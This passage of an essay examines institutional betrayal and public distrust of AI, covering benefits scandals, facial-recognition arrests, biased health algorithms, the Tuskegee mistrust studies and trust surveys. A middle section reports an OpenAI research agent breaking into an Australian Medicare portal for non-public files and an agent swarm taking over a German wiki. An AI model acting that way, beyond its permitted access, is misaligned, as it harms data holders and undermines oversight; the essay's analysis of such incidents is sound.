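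Small mistakes, such as a missing signature, could cost parents a whole year's benefit, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority refused payment plans to parents it had labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. When parents asked for their files, some received pages of blacked-out text. In 2017 one of the authority's lawyers warned that it had acted unlawfully. Knowles and colleagues list the removal of children from their homes among the consequences. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory, and in December of that year a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law.

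The program caused only part of the harm. A fraud team also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to their clients, and strict rules made the repayments so large. A parent whose benefit stopped couldn't easily tell whether a program or an official had first flagged her. Distrust of the tax authority makes sense in either case, but whether distrust of AI in particular makes sense depends on which it was, and most parents had no way to check.

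Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from the mid-2010s until 2019 and used much simpler technology. A computer compared the income that people on benefits reported each fortnight with the yearly income in their tax records. Where the figures disagreed, it often spread the yearly income evenly over the year. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lose her job, and then claim benefits while truthfully reporting no income. Her yearly income would be A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She would appear to have hidden A$1,000 of income for every fortnight she was unemployed, and the government would demand money back.

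People who disputed a debt had to find payslips from years earlier. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people and collected around A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. It also found that a minister had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The victims depended on the government that harmed them, and its response made things worse.

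Robodebt probably wasn't AI, because nothing in the scheme learned from data, and the European Union's AI Act doesn't count software that only carries out rules written by people. It therefore isn't evidence about the accuracy of machine learning. But a person who receives an automated demand cannot see what kind of software produced it, and would have the same reasons to distrust the office either way. They may well remember Robodebt when the office announces that it will use AI.

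### Arrests after facial recognition matches

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Somebody had stolen watches from a shop, and facial recognition software had matched a blurry image of the thief to Williams's old driving licence photo. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him out of a set of photos. By Williams's account, an officer who compared the image with him in person conceded that the computer must have got it wrong. The city's police chief later blamed poor detective work rather than the software.

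A *Washington Post* investigation in January 2025 found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. Most of the people arrested were Black. In several cases police had skipped ordinary checks, such as asking where the suspect had been at the time of the crime.

The dependence condition holds even though Williams had not chosen to rely on the police as a patient chooses a hospital. Residents cannot hire a different police force, and they need the one they have if somebody robs them. The harm combined an act, the arrest, with an omission, the failure to check the match. The response was mixed. Prosecutors dropped the case and the chief admitted mistakes, but only after Williams had spent a night in jail, and it took a lawsuit to get stricter rules. This is still an institutional betrayal, but a less complete one than the Dutch scandal, where officials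 kept up their accusations for years.

It is harder to say whether the software's developer betrayed Williams. If it told the police to treat a match only as a lead, the police are mainly to blame. If it exaggerated how well the software worked on poor images, it shares responsibility, although Williams never depended on the developer.

### Distrusting a machine that distrusts people

Marta, the Dutch parents and Robert Williams all faced an accusation as well as a loss. Knowles and colleagues argue that such accusations are one reason the public distrusts AI. A program used to decide who gets a loan or a benefit in effect rates how trustworthy people are, and people wrongly treated as untrustworthy distrust it in return.

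The argument starts with two mistakes a lender can make, which are lending to someone who won't repay and refusing someone who would have. The first shows up in the accounts, but the second is hard to notice. Suppose a default costs the lender nine times what it earns from a repaid loan. The lender breaks even if 90% of borrowers repay, so a program built to protect its money would refuse anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is lower. If a hundred applicants each had an 80% chance, the program would refuse them all, including about eighty who would have repaid.

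Such a program need not be biased against any group. It can still misjudge a great many honest people, and Knowles and colleagues describe several reasons why nobody may notice:

- with such a strict threshold, the program may rely on weak correlations that have little to do with whether a person is honest;
- applicants whom it refuses never get the chance to show that they would have repaid;
- officials who already believe that fraud is widespread may take a large number of refusals as evidence that the program works.

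In Indiana, for example, an automated system cut off welfare for thousands of people who were entitled to it. The stated reason was that they had failed to cooperate in establishing their eligibility, which could mean as little as a missing signature on a form.

Knowles and colleagues write that being accused of dishonesty hurts more than having your ability doubted, and that it breeds resentment in people who can't disprove the accusation. In the British Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software reported that money was missing from local branches. The Post Office assumed that the people running them had stolen it, and more than 700 faced prosecution. Others paid money they didn't owe because they knew nobody would believe them over the computer. People who have gone through this may reject evidence that the software has improved, because resentment keeps their attention on the original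 wrong.

*Humble Machines* offers a theory and no new data. The theory fits the benefits scandals well, but it explains less of the distrust found in general polls, where many people worry about jobs and privacy and may never have had a program judge them. If wrongful suspicion shaped attitudes to AI in general, the groups that AI systems misjudge most should be the most negative about AI. In Oliver Haimson's survey, this was true of transgender and nonbinary people but not of Black participants. The theory explains more convincingly why people distrust a particular system, or the office that uses it, after the system has accused them or people they know.

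### Harm that nobody sees

Some patients have been wronged by a program they never had a reason to distrust. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. At the score for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

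These patients depended on their hospitals, which harmed them by omission when they failed to offer needed care. The response condition isn't met, because the developer checked the finding on its own data and worked with the researchers to reduce the bias. Whether this was a betrayal or an error depends on how easily the developer and hospitals could have noticed that cost was a poor measure of illness. I think a simple comparison by race would have revealed the problem, which makes the harm at least a failure of care.

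No patient could have noticed the problem herself, because she would have needed to know that the extra care existed, that a program had ranked her for it, and that white patients with the same score were healthier. *Racial Discrimination as a Traumatic Bedrock of Healthcare Avoidance* counts a betrayal by a health system as damaging even when the patient is unaware of it. That is a reasonable claim about harm, but unseen harm can't cause distrust until somebody discloses it. Low distrust in a community is therefore weak evidence that AI systems have treated its members well.

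Disclosure often depends on the organisation with the most to lose from it. Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves, such as searching websites) had taken over a German wiki site. According to the report, OpenAI failed to disclose this and confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story.

### Delay and mistaken perceptions in the Medicare breach

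Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, in June 2026. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had been researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to Services Australia's Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw the message a day and a half later.

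Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and criticised the delay in disclosing it and the use of a general mailbox, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet called the timing and method of disclosure inadequate but described OpenAI's later cooperation as constructive. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

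The delay is clear, but the other conditions are doubtful. Australians depend on Services Australia to look after their Medicare data, while most of them had no relationship with OpenAI in this matter. The portal held non-sensitive information, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records. Services Australia had left a weakness in the portal, which might count as an omission, but it is hard to identify a patient whom this harmed.

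The government has a stronger claim than the patients to have been let down. PM&C notes that AI developers can see more of their models' behaviour and risks than anyone else, so a government that wants to oversee developers has to rely on them to report incidents. By delaying, OpenAI failed a government that depended on it for information. But Smith and Freyd's concept is about harm to individuals, so calling this an institutional betrayal would stretch the concept.

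Many Australians could still feel betrayed. Someone who read only that an AI had hacked Medicare might reasonably fear that a company now had her medical history, and so distrust both OpenAI and Services Australia, even though the harm she feared had probably not happened.

The facts were also uncertain at first. On 25 September, Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's archived code directed visitors to a data source that required no login. The agent might only have followed those directions, in which case the government would have blamed OpenAI for a website the government had configured badly. Information Age describes documents, released by the government in November, that make this less likely. OpenAI had written in its email that the agent made the server carry out instructions and created a small test file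 on it, and Services Australia's testers confirmed a vulnerability.

Surveys of betrayal have the same difficulty with mistaken perceptions. In Smith's study, a patient who wrongly believed that her hospital had covered up a mistake would have marked the same item as a patient who was right, and a patient who never learned of a cover-up would have left it blank.

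## How harm to some members changes what a group believes

Institutional betrayal harms particular people, such as Robert Williams or the Dutch parents, but it can also make others who only hear about it distrust the institution. Researchers use the term "vicarious experience" for learning about an institution from what happened to someone else. Someone who knows little about how an office will treat her can learn something from how it treated a person like her, so her distrust may be more than a response to rumour, even if the office never harmed her.

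In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, the economists Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) examined whether older Black men in the United States avoided doctors after the press revealed the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1972, although very few of them had been in it. In an appendix, Alsan and Wanamaker (2017) describe a mathematical model of how the news could have changed these men's beliefs.

### A model of belief and avoidance

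The model is Bayesian, meaning that people start with a degree of belief and revise it by the rules of probability when they receive evidence. A person in the model doesn't know which of two situations she is in. In the good situation, most doctors would treat her properly, and in the bad situation most would not. Three numbers describe her position:

- π, her prior, is the probability she gives to the good situation before any news arrives;
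- q, the accuracy of a signal, is the share of trustworthy doctors in the good situation, and is more than one half (in the bad situation the share is only 1 − q);
- c is the cost of a visit in time, money and discomfort, as a fraction of what a visit to a trustworthy doctor is worth to her.

A signal is a good or bad experience with a doctor. If q is 0.8, a patient has a bad experience with probability 0.2 in the good situation and 0.8 in the bad one. A single bad experience therefore doesn't prove that most doctors are untrustworthy, but it makes this more likely. Bayes' rule gives her new belief in the good situation:

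belief after a bad signal = (1 − q)π / [(1 − q)π + q(1 − π)]

The top of the fraction is the chance that the situation is good and she receives a bad signal. The bottom is the total chance that she receives a bad signal, whether the situation is good or bad.

Suppose π is 0.7, q is 0.8, and there are 100 towns that look the same to her. In 70 of them most doctors are trustworthy, and a bad signal occurs in 20% of these, or 14 towns. In the other 30 most doctors are untrustworthy, and a bad signal occurs in 80% of these, or 24 towns. If she receives a bad signal, she must be in one of these 38 towns, and most doctors are trustworthy in 14 of them. Her belief that most doctors in her town are trustworthy therefore falls from 0.70 to 14/38, or about 0.37.

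Whether she then sees a doctor also depends on the cost. Her chance of meeting a trustworthy doctor is πq + (1 − π)(1 − q), using her latest belief for π, and she goes if this is greater than c. Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest belief at which a visit is worthwhile:

threshold = (q + c − 1) / (2q − 1)

If c is 0.5, the threshold is 0.3/0.6, which is also 0.5.

In the model, the news about Tuskegee is one more bad signal, but only for people close to the victims. They hear the news and think it applies to people like themselves. More distant people either don't hear it or don't think it is relevant to how doctors will treat them, so their beliefs stay the same. The table shows what happens to four people who all start with a prior of 0.70.

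| Person | Belief just before the news | Belief after the news | Chance of a trustworthy doctor | Sees a doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, no earlier experience | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Near, no earlier experience | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.42 | No |
| Near, one good experience | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Near, one bad experience | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.28 | No |

The third person's good experience had raised her belief to 0.90, and the news lowers it back to 0.70, because two opposite signals of equal accuracy cancel out. The fourth person was already avoiding doctors. Only the second person, whom no doctor has ever harmed, changes her behaviour because of the news.

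Earlier experience protects trust only if it was good. Alsan and Wanamaker show that, among near people, those with experience will on average believe in doctors more than those without it, but their proof assumes that most doctors are trustworthy. If they are, 80% of visits in the example go well, and the average belief is about 0.59 among experienced people and 0.37 among inexperienced people. If most doctors are untrustworthy, the average among experienced people is about 0.24. The assumption that most doctors were trustworthy is doubtful for older Black Americans in the South, where three-quarters of hospitals still had separate wings for Black and white patients in April 1966.

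In the model, people can also distrust doctors without avoiding them. Suppose the fourth person develops chest pain, and a good doctor becomes worth twice as much to her. Her threshold falls to about 0.08, and she goes to hospital although she still thinks most doctors are untrustworthy. Hospital staff who looked only at emergency admissions could easily miss her distrust.

The model has a weakness, which is that it gives a national scandal the same weight as one visit to a doctor. Tuskegee arguably deserved more weight, because a government agency had deceived hundreds of men for forty years. But there is also a reason to give scandals less weight, since journalists look for them and might well find one even if most doctors were trustworthy. If such news had a 90% chance of appearing in the bad situation and a 60% chance in the good one, the second person's belief would fall only to 0.61,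 and she would still see a doctor. The weight a scandal deserves therefore depends partly on how surprising the news would be if the institution were mostly sound.

### The same steps for a benefits program

Alsan and Wanamaker's model is about doctors, but this invented example shows how it might apply to AI. Suppose a city uses a program to decide who gets a heating grant, and a newspaper reports that the program wrongly accused a Somali mother of fraud. In the good situation, the program treats 80% of applications from people like the applicant fairly, and in the bad situation only 20%. Everyone again starts with a prior of 0.7, and applying takes effort equivalent to half the value of the grant.

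Colin reads the story and assumes the program has difficulty with Somali names, so his belief stays at 0.70 and he applies. Sagal is Somali and has never applied. Her belief falls to 0.37, so she spends the winter without the grant. Her brother Abdi received the grant last year, which had raised his belief to 0.90. The story lowers it back to 0.70, and he applies again. If many Somali residents reason as Sagal does, the city faces group-level distrust.

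A patient who meets a bad doctor can hope that the next one is better, but a program normally applies the same rules to every file. Its mistake with one person may therefore be stronger evidence about how similar people will be treated than one doctor's mistake would be. In the calculation, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower Sagal's belief to 0.21.

It is also harder to know who is similar to the victim. The program may have accused the mother because her income changed from month to month, not because she is Somali. In that case Colin, who drives a taxi and earns a different amount every week, has more to fear than Sagal, who has a fixed salary. Neither can see what the program looks for, so they judge how similar they are to the mother by what they read about her in the newspaper.

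Abdi's good experience can offset the story only if he knows that a program, not a clerk, approved his application. People are probably more likely to ask how an office reached its decision after a refusal than after an approval, so they may learn of a program's mistakes more often than its successes.

### What happened after the disclosure of 1972

Alsan and Wanamaker tested their ideas by comparing groups of people who resembled the men in the Tuskegee study to different degrees. They expected news of the study to affect older Black men most, with a stronger effect the closer they lived to Tuskegee.

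Their method, a triple difference, compares outcomes before and after 1972, between Black and white men, and between places near Tuskegee and far from it. In an invented example, Black men near Tuskegee went from 5 doctor visits a year before 1972 to 4 afterwards, while white men there went from 5 to 5.5, so Black men lost 1.5 visits relative to white men. Far away, Black men went from 5 to 5.2 and white men from 5 to 5.5, a relative loss of 0.3. The triple difference is 1.5 minus 0.3, or a loss of 1.2 visits. A change that affected all men near Tuskegee equally can't explain this loss, and neither can a change that affected Black men equally across the country.

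Alsan and Wanamaker then repeated the analysis with Black women in place of white men. This rules out explanations based on changes that affected all Black people in an area, such as easier access to hospitals after desegregation. The remaining possible causes are those that began around 1972, affected older Black men in particular, and were stronger near Tuskegee.

The figures on doctor visits come from a national health survey for 1969 to 1977 and cover people aged 45 to 74. The main analysis leaves out male veterans because the model predicts that their earlier contact with doctors would protect their trust. Death records cover 1968 to 1987. Alsan and Wanamaker measured mistrust using responses to a 1998 survey about whether people trusted their doctor's judgement and whether they worried that doctors would deny them needed treatment.

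The table gives the estimated effect on Black men of living one standard deviation closer to Tuskegee. One standard deviation is about 680 kilometres in the data on visits and 810 kilometres in the data on deaths. A log point is roughly one per cent.

| Outcome | Compared with white men | Compared with Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Mistrust of doctors in 1998 | +9 percentage points | +12 percentage points |
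| Contacts with a doctor outside hospital, per year | −1.29 | −0.97 |
| Chance of a hospital admission in a year | −1.7 percentage points | −1.2 percentage points |
| Deaths from all causes | +3.5 log points | +6.9 log points |
| Deaths from chronic disease | +5.3 log points | +8.5 log points |

The drop in contacts with doctors amounts to 20–30% of the average for Black men before the disclosure. Black men also spent about half a night longer in hospital per year, even though fewer of them went, which could mean that they waited until they were more ill. From the data on deaths, Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the disclosure shortened Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, or 1.5 years in the version published in 2018. This would be about 35% of the gap in life expectancy between Black and white men in 1980.

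Several checks support their interpretation. Among older adults, deaths of Black and white men converged until the early 1970s and then moved apart, while deaths of Black and white women kept converging. Visits by children showed no similar pattern, and the disclosure had no apparent effect on violent deaths. Black men near Tuskegee became slightly more likely to see a dentist, so they don't seem to have avoided all health care.

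Alsan and Wanamaker also replaced Tuskegee with every other state or area in their data, to see whether places with no scandal produced equally large effects. The Tuskegee effect on visits was larger than 92% of the others. The effect on deaths from chronic disease was larger than 92% of the others in the comparison with white men, and 98% in the comparison with Black women. This evidence is helpful but not overwhelming, because in two of the three tests about one place in twelve produced an effect at least as large as Tuskegee's. Some of those places may be close to Tuskegee, however, in which case distances from them would be nearly the same as distances from Tuskegee.

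### The dispute over the findings

Alsan and Wanamaker's study drew objections early on. The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* points out that a circle around Tuskegee covers almost exactly the Deep South, where health disparities could have grown for many other reasons. Alsan and Wanamaker had partly dealt with this by showing that their results held when they compared only southern areas with one another, and when they accounted for each area's distance from Dallas, another southern city. These checks make a general southern trend unlikely, but they can't rule out something else that happened to older Black men in and around Alabama.

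The evidence on mistrust is weaker than the evidence on visits. Bill Gardner, in The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men’s health*, notes that the survey asked its questions about doctors only in 1998. Nobody knows how much Black men near Tuskegee trusted doctors in 1971, so their greater mistrust could have existed before the disclosure. On the other hand, the surveys may have missed some of the most distrustful men, because some may have died before 1998 and others may have refused to answer a health survey because the agency behind the Tuskegee study sponsored it.

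Critics also found it odd that the news seemed to affect only men. Alsan and Wanamaker suggest that this was because most women had met doctors when they gave birth, and that women identified less with male victims. But Black men and women presumably talked to each other about their fears, and some wives of the men in the study had caught syphilis from them, so women had their own reasons to take the news personally.

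A partial answer from the model is that a woman whose belief fell from 0.90 to 0.70 would trust doctors less but still visit them. But the 1998 survey doesn't support this. If Black women near Tuskegee had also become more mistrustful, the gap between them and Black men should have been smaller than the gap between white and Black men, but it was larger.

Another reason for caution is that Alsan and Wanamaker left Los Angeles and San Francisco, which held most of the Black population of the West, out of the comparisons based on distance. They did so because distance didn't seem to work well as a measure for those cities, but removing the places where a measure fails can make it look more reliable than it is. When they instead measured proximity by the share of an area's Black migrants who had come from Alabama, they included both cities and again found more deaths from chronic disease, but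 the increase was smaller, at 3.6 to 3.8 log points.

The effect on deaths is also large for its supposed cause. Alsan and Wanamaker cite research in which opening a community health centre reduced adult deaths by at most 2%. It would be surprising if hearing about a scandal changed death rates by more than that, although it could have if the news kept enough men away from doctors for years.

In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024), the economist Robert Kaestner examined the data himself and concluded that Alsan and Wanamaker had not provided credible evidence that the Tuskegee study increased deaths among Black men. He accepts that the study could plausibly have made Black people mistrust the medical profession, but he argues that Alsan and Wanamaker's theory rests on unsupported assumptions and that their statistical methods are faulty. Econ Journal Watch published his article in *Volume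 21, Issue 2, September 2024*, and its editors invited Alsan and Wanamaker to reply. As of May 2026, the journal listed no reply from them, though this doesn't show that Kaestner is right.

The 1.5-year figure is the least secure result because it holds only if the news caused mistrust, the mistrust kept men from doctors, and this killed enough of them to change life expectancy. It shouldn't be used as an estimate of the harm distrust does. Kaestner's conclusion is only about deaths, but the estimates for doctor visits come from the same triple-difference method, so a fault in the method could affect them too. The finding of mistrust near Tuskegee in 1998 doesn't depend on that method's comparison over time, but this also means it can't show that the disclosure caused the mistrust.

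A later study found a similar pattern with COVID-19 vaccines. Black Americans living closer to Tuskegee were much slower to get vaccinated than their white neighbours (Baggett, 2024, *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust*). This makes it more plausible that distrust is unusually strong in the area. But nearly fifty years had passed since the disclosure, and people there had many other reasons to be wary of the government and its doctors.

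Despite the dispute, the model's arithmetic still shows that someone can reasonably come to avoid an institution that never harmed her if she thinks the news applies to her. This limited conclusion would hold even if no man in Alabama had reasoned this way.

### Whether people treat another's harm as evidence about themselves

The whole model depends on that condition, and members of the same group don't always meet it. Yusuf, the tenant who writes fluent English, might treat a neighbour's lost repair request as evidence about the neighbour's chances but not about his own.

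Alsan and Wanamaker treat proximity as all or nothing, but it can also come in degrees. Suppose Sagal thinks there is a 50% chance that the mother's case applies to her. Her belief is then about 0.53, halfway between 0.37 and 0.70, and she applies for the grant after all. With these numbers, she would stay away only if she put that chance above 60%. A small difference in how strongly people identify with a victim can therefore decide whether they use a service.

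Political scientists use "linked fate" to mean the belief that what happens to one's group will affect one's own life. Michael Dawson, who studied it among Black Americans, argued that where race had long shaped people's lives, it was sensible for them to use their group's interests as a guide to their own. If a hospital treats patients differently by race, a Black patient can learn from how it treated another Black patient. But linked fate is a belief about life in general, so someone could hold it firmly and still think her own hospital is an exception.

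Alsan and Wanamaker inferred whether people identified with the men in the Tuskegee study from their race, sex, age and distance from Tuskegee, because they had no direct measure. They supported this inference with other research, including a 1979 survey in which 78% of Black men born in the South felt "very close" to poor Black people, compared with 60% of those born elsewhere. The men in the study were mostly poor, so this fits the idea that southern Black men identified with them more. But people can feel close to the poor without expecting doctors to treat them the same way.

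Opinions of the police provide a more direct comparison. In March 1991 police officers in Los Angeles beat Rodney King, a Black motorist, and the case received national attention. Alsan and Wanamaker compared polls from 1989 and 1992 that asked whether police in most cities treated Black people as fairly as white people. The share who said no rose by 18% among Black men and 7% among Black women, but fell among white people.

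One would expect this order if people learn most from harm to those who resemble them. Black women's views also changed, which suggests that sharing a victim's race can matter even without sharing his sex. But the question was about Black people in general, so a man could change his answer without expecting the police to beat him. The polls were also three years apart, so other events could have changed people's minds.

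Alsan and Wanamaker also cite brain studies in which people reacted more strongly to the experiences of their own group, and psychological research suggesting that men base trust more on shared groups and women more on personal relationships. The brain studies concern empathy, and a person can feel sorry for a victim without changing her mind about her own doctor. The claim about women is hard to reconcile with the Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale, whose developers had women in mind.

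In the Tuskegee data, doctor visits fell more among Black men with less income and education. Alsan and Wanamaker think these men identified more with the victims, who were mostly poor and illiterate. The model allows another explanation: a visit costs a poor man a larger share of what he has. Suppose the news lowers two men's belief to 0.37, but the cost of a visit is 0.5 for the poorer man and 0.3 for the other. The poorer man has a threshold of 0.5 and stays at home, while the other has a threshold of about 0.17 and sees his doctor. The records would show a drop in visits only for the poorer man, even though both men identify with the victims and distrust doctors to the same degree.

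Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2018), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, tested the effect of sharing an identity with a doctor rather than with victims. They randomly assigned Black men in Oakland, California, to a Black or a non-Black male doctor. The men chose which preventive services they wanted before they met the doctor and again after talking to him. Before the meeting, the two groups chose about the same number of services. Afterwards, the men who had met a Black doctor were much more likely to choose each service, especially invasive ones.

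Knowing the doctor's race apparently had little effect until the men had spoken to him. Shared identity may therefore work partly by improving conversations, and less by leading people to infer that those like them are safe. But the men had all agreed to come to a clinic, so the experiment leaves out those who distrusted doctors too much to go.

None of this research follows the same people from hearing about a victim to changing their own plans. An experiment on AI could do this fairly easily by first asking people whether they would apply for a grant if an AI program chose the recipients, and then showing them a news report about someone the program had wrongly refused. Some would read about a victim of their own ethnicity, and others about a victim who shared only their kind of job or income. If people like Sagal gave up on the grant after reading about the victim of their own ethnicity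 but not after reading about the other victim, ethnicity would matter more to them than job or income, the features the program is likely to use.

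## How distrust passes from institutions to AI, and from one AI system to others

People also distrust AI systems that, as far as they know, have harmed nobody. Suppose Dora, who distrusts her local hospital because of how it treated her sister, learns that it now uses a program to read X-rays. She knows nothing about the program, but she expects that the hospital bought a cheap one and will cover up its mistakes. Her neighbour Piotr trusts the hospital, but he has read that a program in another city missed several tumours, and he expects this one to miss tumours too.

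Spillover means extending a judgment about one institution or system to others. Dora's distrust passes from an institution to the AI it uses, and Piotr's from one AI system to another. Piotr might be satisfied if the hospital showed that its program came from a different company and worked well, but Dora would still wonder what the hospital does when the program is wrong.

### From a health system to its AI

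The best evidence of distrust like Dora's comes from a national survey of 2,039 US adults in June and July 2023, reported in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025). About two-thirds (65.8%) had low trust that their health care system would use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool didn't harm them.

People with high general trust in the health system had 4.29 times the odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly (confidence interval 3.25 to 5.67). The odds are the number of people who trust the system with AI divided by the number who don't. For example, if 20 of every 100 people with low general trust trusted the system with AI, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds for people with high general trust would be 4.29 times that, or about 1.07, which means about 52 of every 100 would trust the system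 with AI.

People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less trusting, with an odds ratio of 0.66 (0.48 to 0.92). In the same illustration, this would lower the 52 to about 41. The estimate compares people with similar general trust. If discrimination also makes people trust the health system less, as seems likely, its full association with distrust of AI is stronger than this estimate. Respondents described their own treatment, so this isn't evidence about people who have only heard of discrimination against others.

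Nong and Platt found no association between knowledge of AI and trust in how health systems use it. They measured knowledge with a single true-or-false statement, that AI tools can be programmed to recommend treatments to a doctor. Someone who guessed would be right half the time, so a study with a better test might well find an association.

The wording of the main question may also explain part of the strong link with general trust. Someone who distrusts her health system might doubt that it would use anything responsibly, including a new billing system. Asking the same people about AI and another technology would show how much of their distrust concerns AI in particular. Because Nong and Platt surveyed people only once, they can't show that distrust of the system came before distrust of AI.

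Among respondents with similar general trust and experiences of discrimination, Black respondents were no less trusting than white respondents and were somewhat more likely to think the system would protect them from harmful AI (odds ratio 1.37). This fits the polls in which Black Americans are no more negative about AI than white Americans. However, adjusting for general trust removes one of the main reasons the two groups might differ, so the result doesn't measure the overall difference in trust between them.

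Interviews about childbirth illustrate how distrust of an institution reaches its software. Participants in *Where is this coming from?* (2026) described unequal treatment of Black and Brown patients, and some feared that an AI service would share their data with child protective services. A pregnant woman with this fear might believe that a chatbot's advice about alcohol is accurate but still not tell it that she has been drinking. Improving the chatbot's answers wouldn't help, because she is worried about who will read the conversation.

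Trust in an institution doesn't seem to pass to its AI as readily as distrust does. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, 86.2% of patients trusted health care institutions, but they were cautious about AI and wanted a doctor to remain in charge. About half had little or no familiarity with AI, so some of this caution was probably uncertainty rather than distrust.

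People can also use AI without going through a health system. According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of US adults use chatbots for health reasons. Some 18% use them for information they are uncomfortable talking about, and 15% for help deciding whether to see a doctor. These figures don't show how many of these users distrust doctors, but a person like Dora could find a chatbot appealing because her hospital doesn't run it.

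### Whether distrust of doctors makes AI more attractive

Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether people who mistrust doctors would still prefer them to a machine. They recruited 187 people in the United States, 45% of them Black and the rest white, who filled in the Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale. A week later, the participants imagined sending photos of their skin for a cancer check. Some read that a physician would examine the photos, and others that an AI would. The descriptions were otherwise the same, and said that the physician or AI had learned to recognise skin cancer from a large set of images. Participants then rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7.

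Lee and Rich divided the participants at the median mistrust score, with these results:

| Medical mistrust | Trust in the physician | Trust in the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.78 | 4.98 | 0.80 |
| High | 5.01 | 4.66 | 0.35 |

Participants with low mistrust clearly trusted the physician more than the AI. Among those with high mistrust, the difference was not statistically significant, and Lee and Rich concluded that these participants found the two equally trustworthy.

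The data don't justify this conclusion, because a non-significant result doesn't show that the true difference is zero. Judging by the standard errors, the difference among people with high mistrust could plausibly be anything from about −0.2 to 0.9. They may trust the AI slightly more than the physician, or prefer the physician as strongly as everyone else does.

It isn't clear that people with high and low mistrust differ in their preference for the physician. The preference was 0.45 points weaker among those with high mistrust, but the standard error is about 0.36, so chance could easily have produced the difference. Lee and Rich didn't report a direct test of it. With fewer than 50 people per cell on average, the study could have reliably detected only a large difference.

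Dividing people at the median further weakened the test, because it put a participant who scored just above the middle in the same group as the most mistrustful person in the sample. The "high" group was high only relative to the other participants, averaging about 4.3 on Lee and Rich's seven-point version of the scale, barely above the midpoint. People who firmly believe that doctors mistreat their group might have answered differently. Most of the high group was also Black and most of the low group was white, which makes it hard to separate mistrust from other differences between Black and white participants.

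Lee and Rich's results are compatible with Nong and Platt's, because someone may trust medical AI less than her neighbours do and still trust it about as much as she trusts a doctor. Nong and Platt compared how much different people trusted the same health system with AI. The equivalent in Lee and Rich's table is to compare the two numbers in a column. People with high mistrust rated the physician 0.77 points lower than people with low mistrust did, and the AI 0.32 points lower. The difference for the AI could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as in the national survey.

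The AI's role also differed between the studies. Lee and Rich's AI replaced the doctor, while Nong and Platt asked about AI used by a health system. Dora could welcome an independent skin-cancer app but reject the same software when her hospital offers it.

Lee and Rich then interviewed 21 people, most of whom had fairly high mistrust. Six said AI couldn't be biased, and three of these expected it to avoid doctors' prejudices against Black patients. Another six, all Black and with medium or high mistrust, worried that AI would be biased. One wanted to know who the developers had tested it on, because sensors had often worked poorly on dark skin. If the experiment's participants were divided in the same way, the high-mistrust group's average would combine two opposite reactions.

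A promise of fairness could also backfire. One interviewee became more worried when she read that the developers had worked to make the AI fair, because she hadn't previously considered that it might be unfair. Most interviewees preferred a description with a promise to eliminate racial and other discrimination, but the most mistrustful doubted that the effort was sincere or would work.

Related experiments give mixed support to the idea that distrust of people makes algorithms more attractive. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) found that people favoured algorithms more when inequality seemed threatening. *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) found, in seven experiments with 961 participants, that people who blamed inequality on external causes also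 favoured algorithms more. But these studies concern inequality in general, and people can be angry about inequality without distrusting their own doctors.

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) found that over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about redistributing money, but worries about human bias didn't explain the preference. In a diagnosis experiment reported by HealthITAnalytics, Black patients were less likely than white patients to choose AI. It is still unclear whether medical mistrust makes people more willing to use AI.

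Preferences may also depend on which human the AI would replace. One of Lee and Rich's interviewees, a Black woman with high mistrust, said doctors had mostly treated her fairly because she lived in a Black community and usually saw Black or other minority doctors. She might have more to lose from an AI screening program than a patient whose doctors never listen.

### From one algorithm's failure to another's

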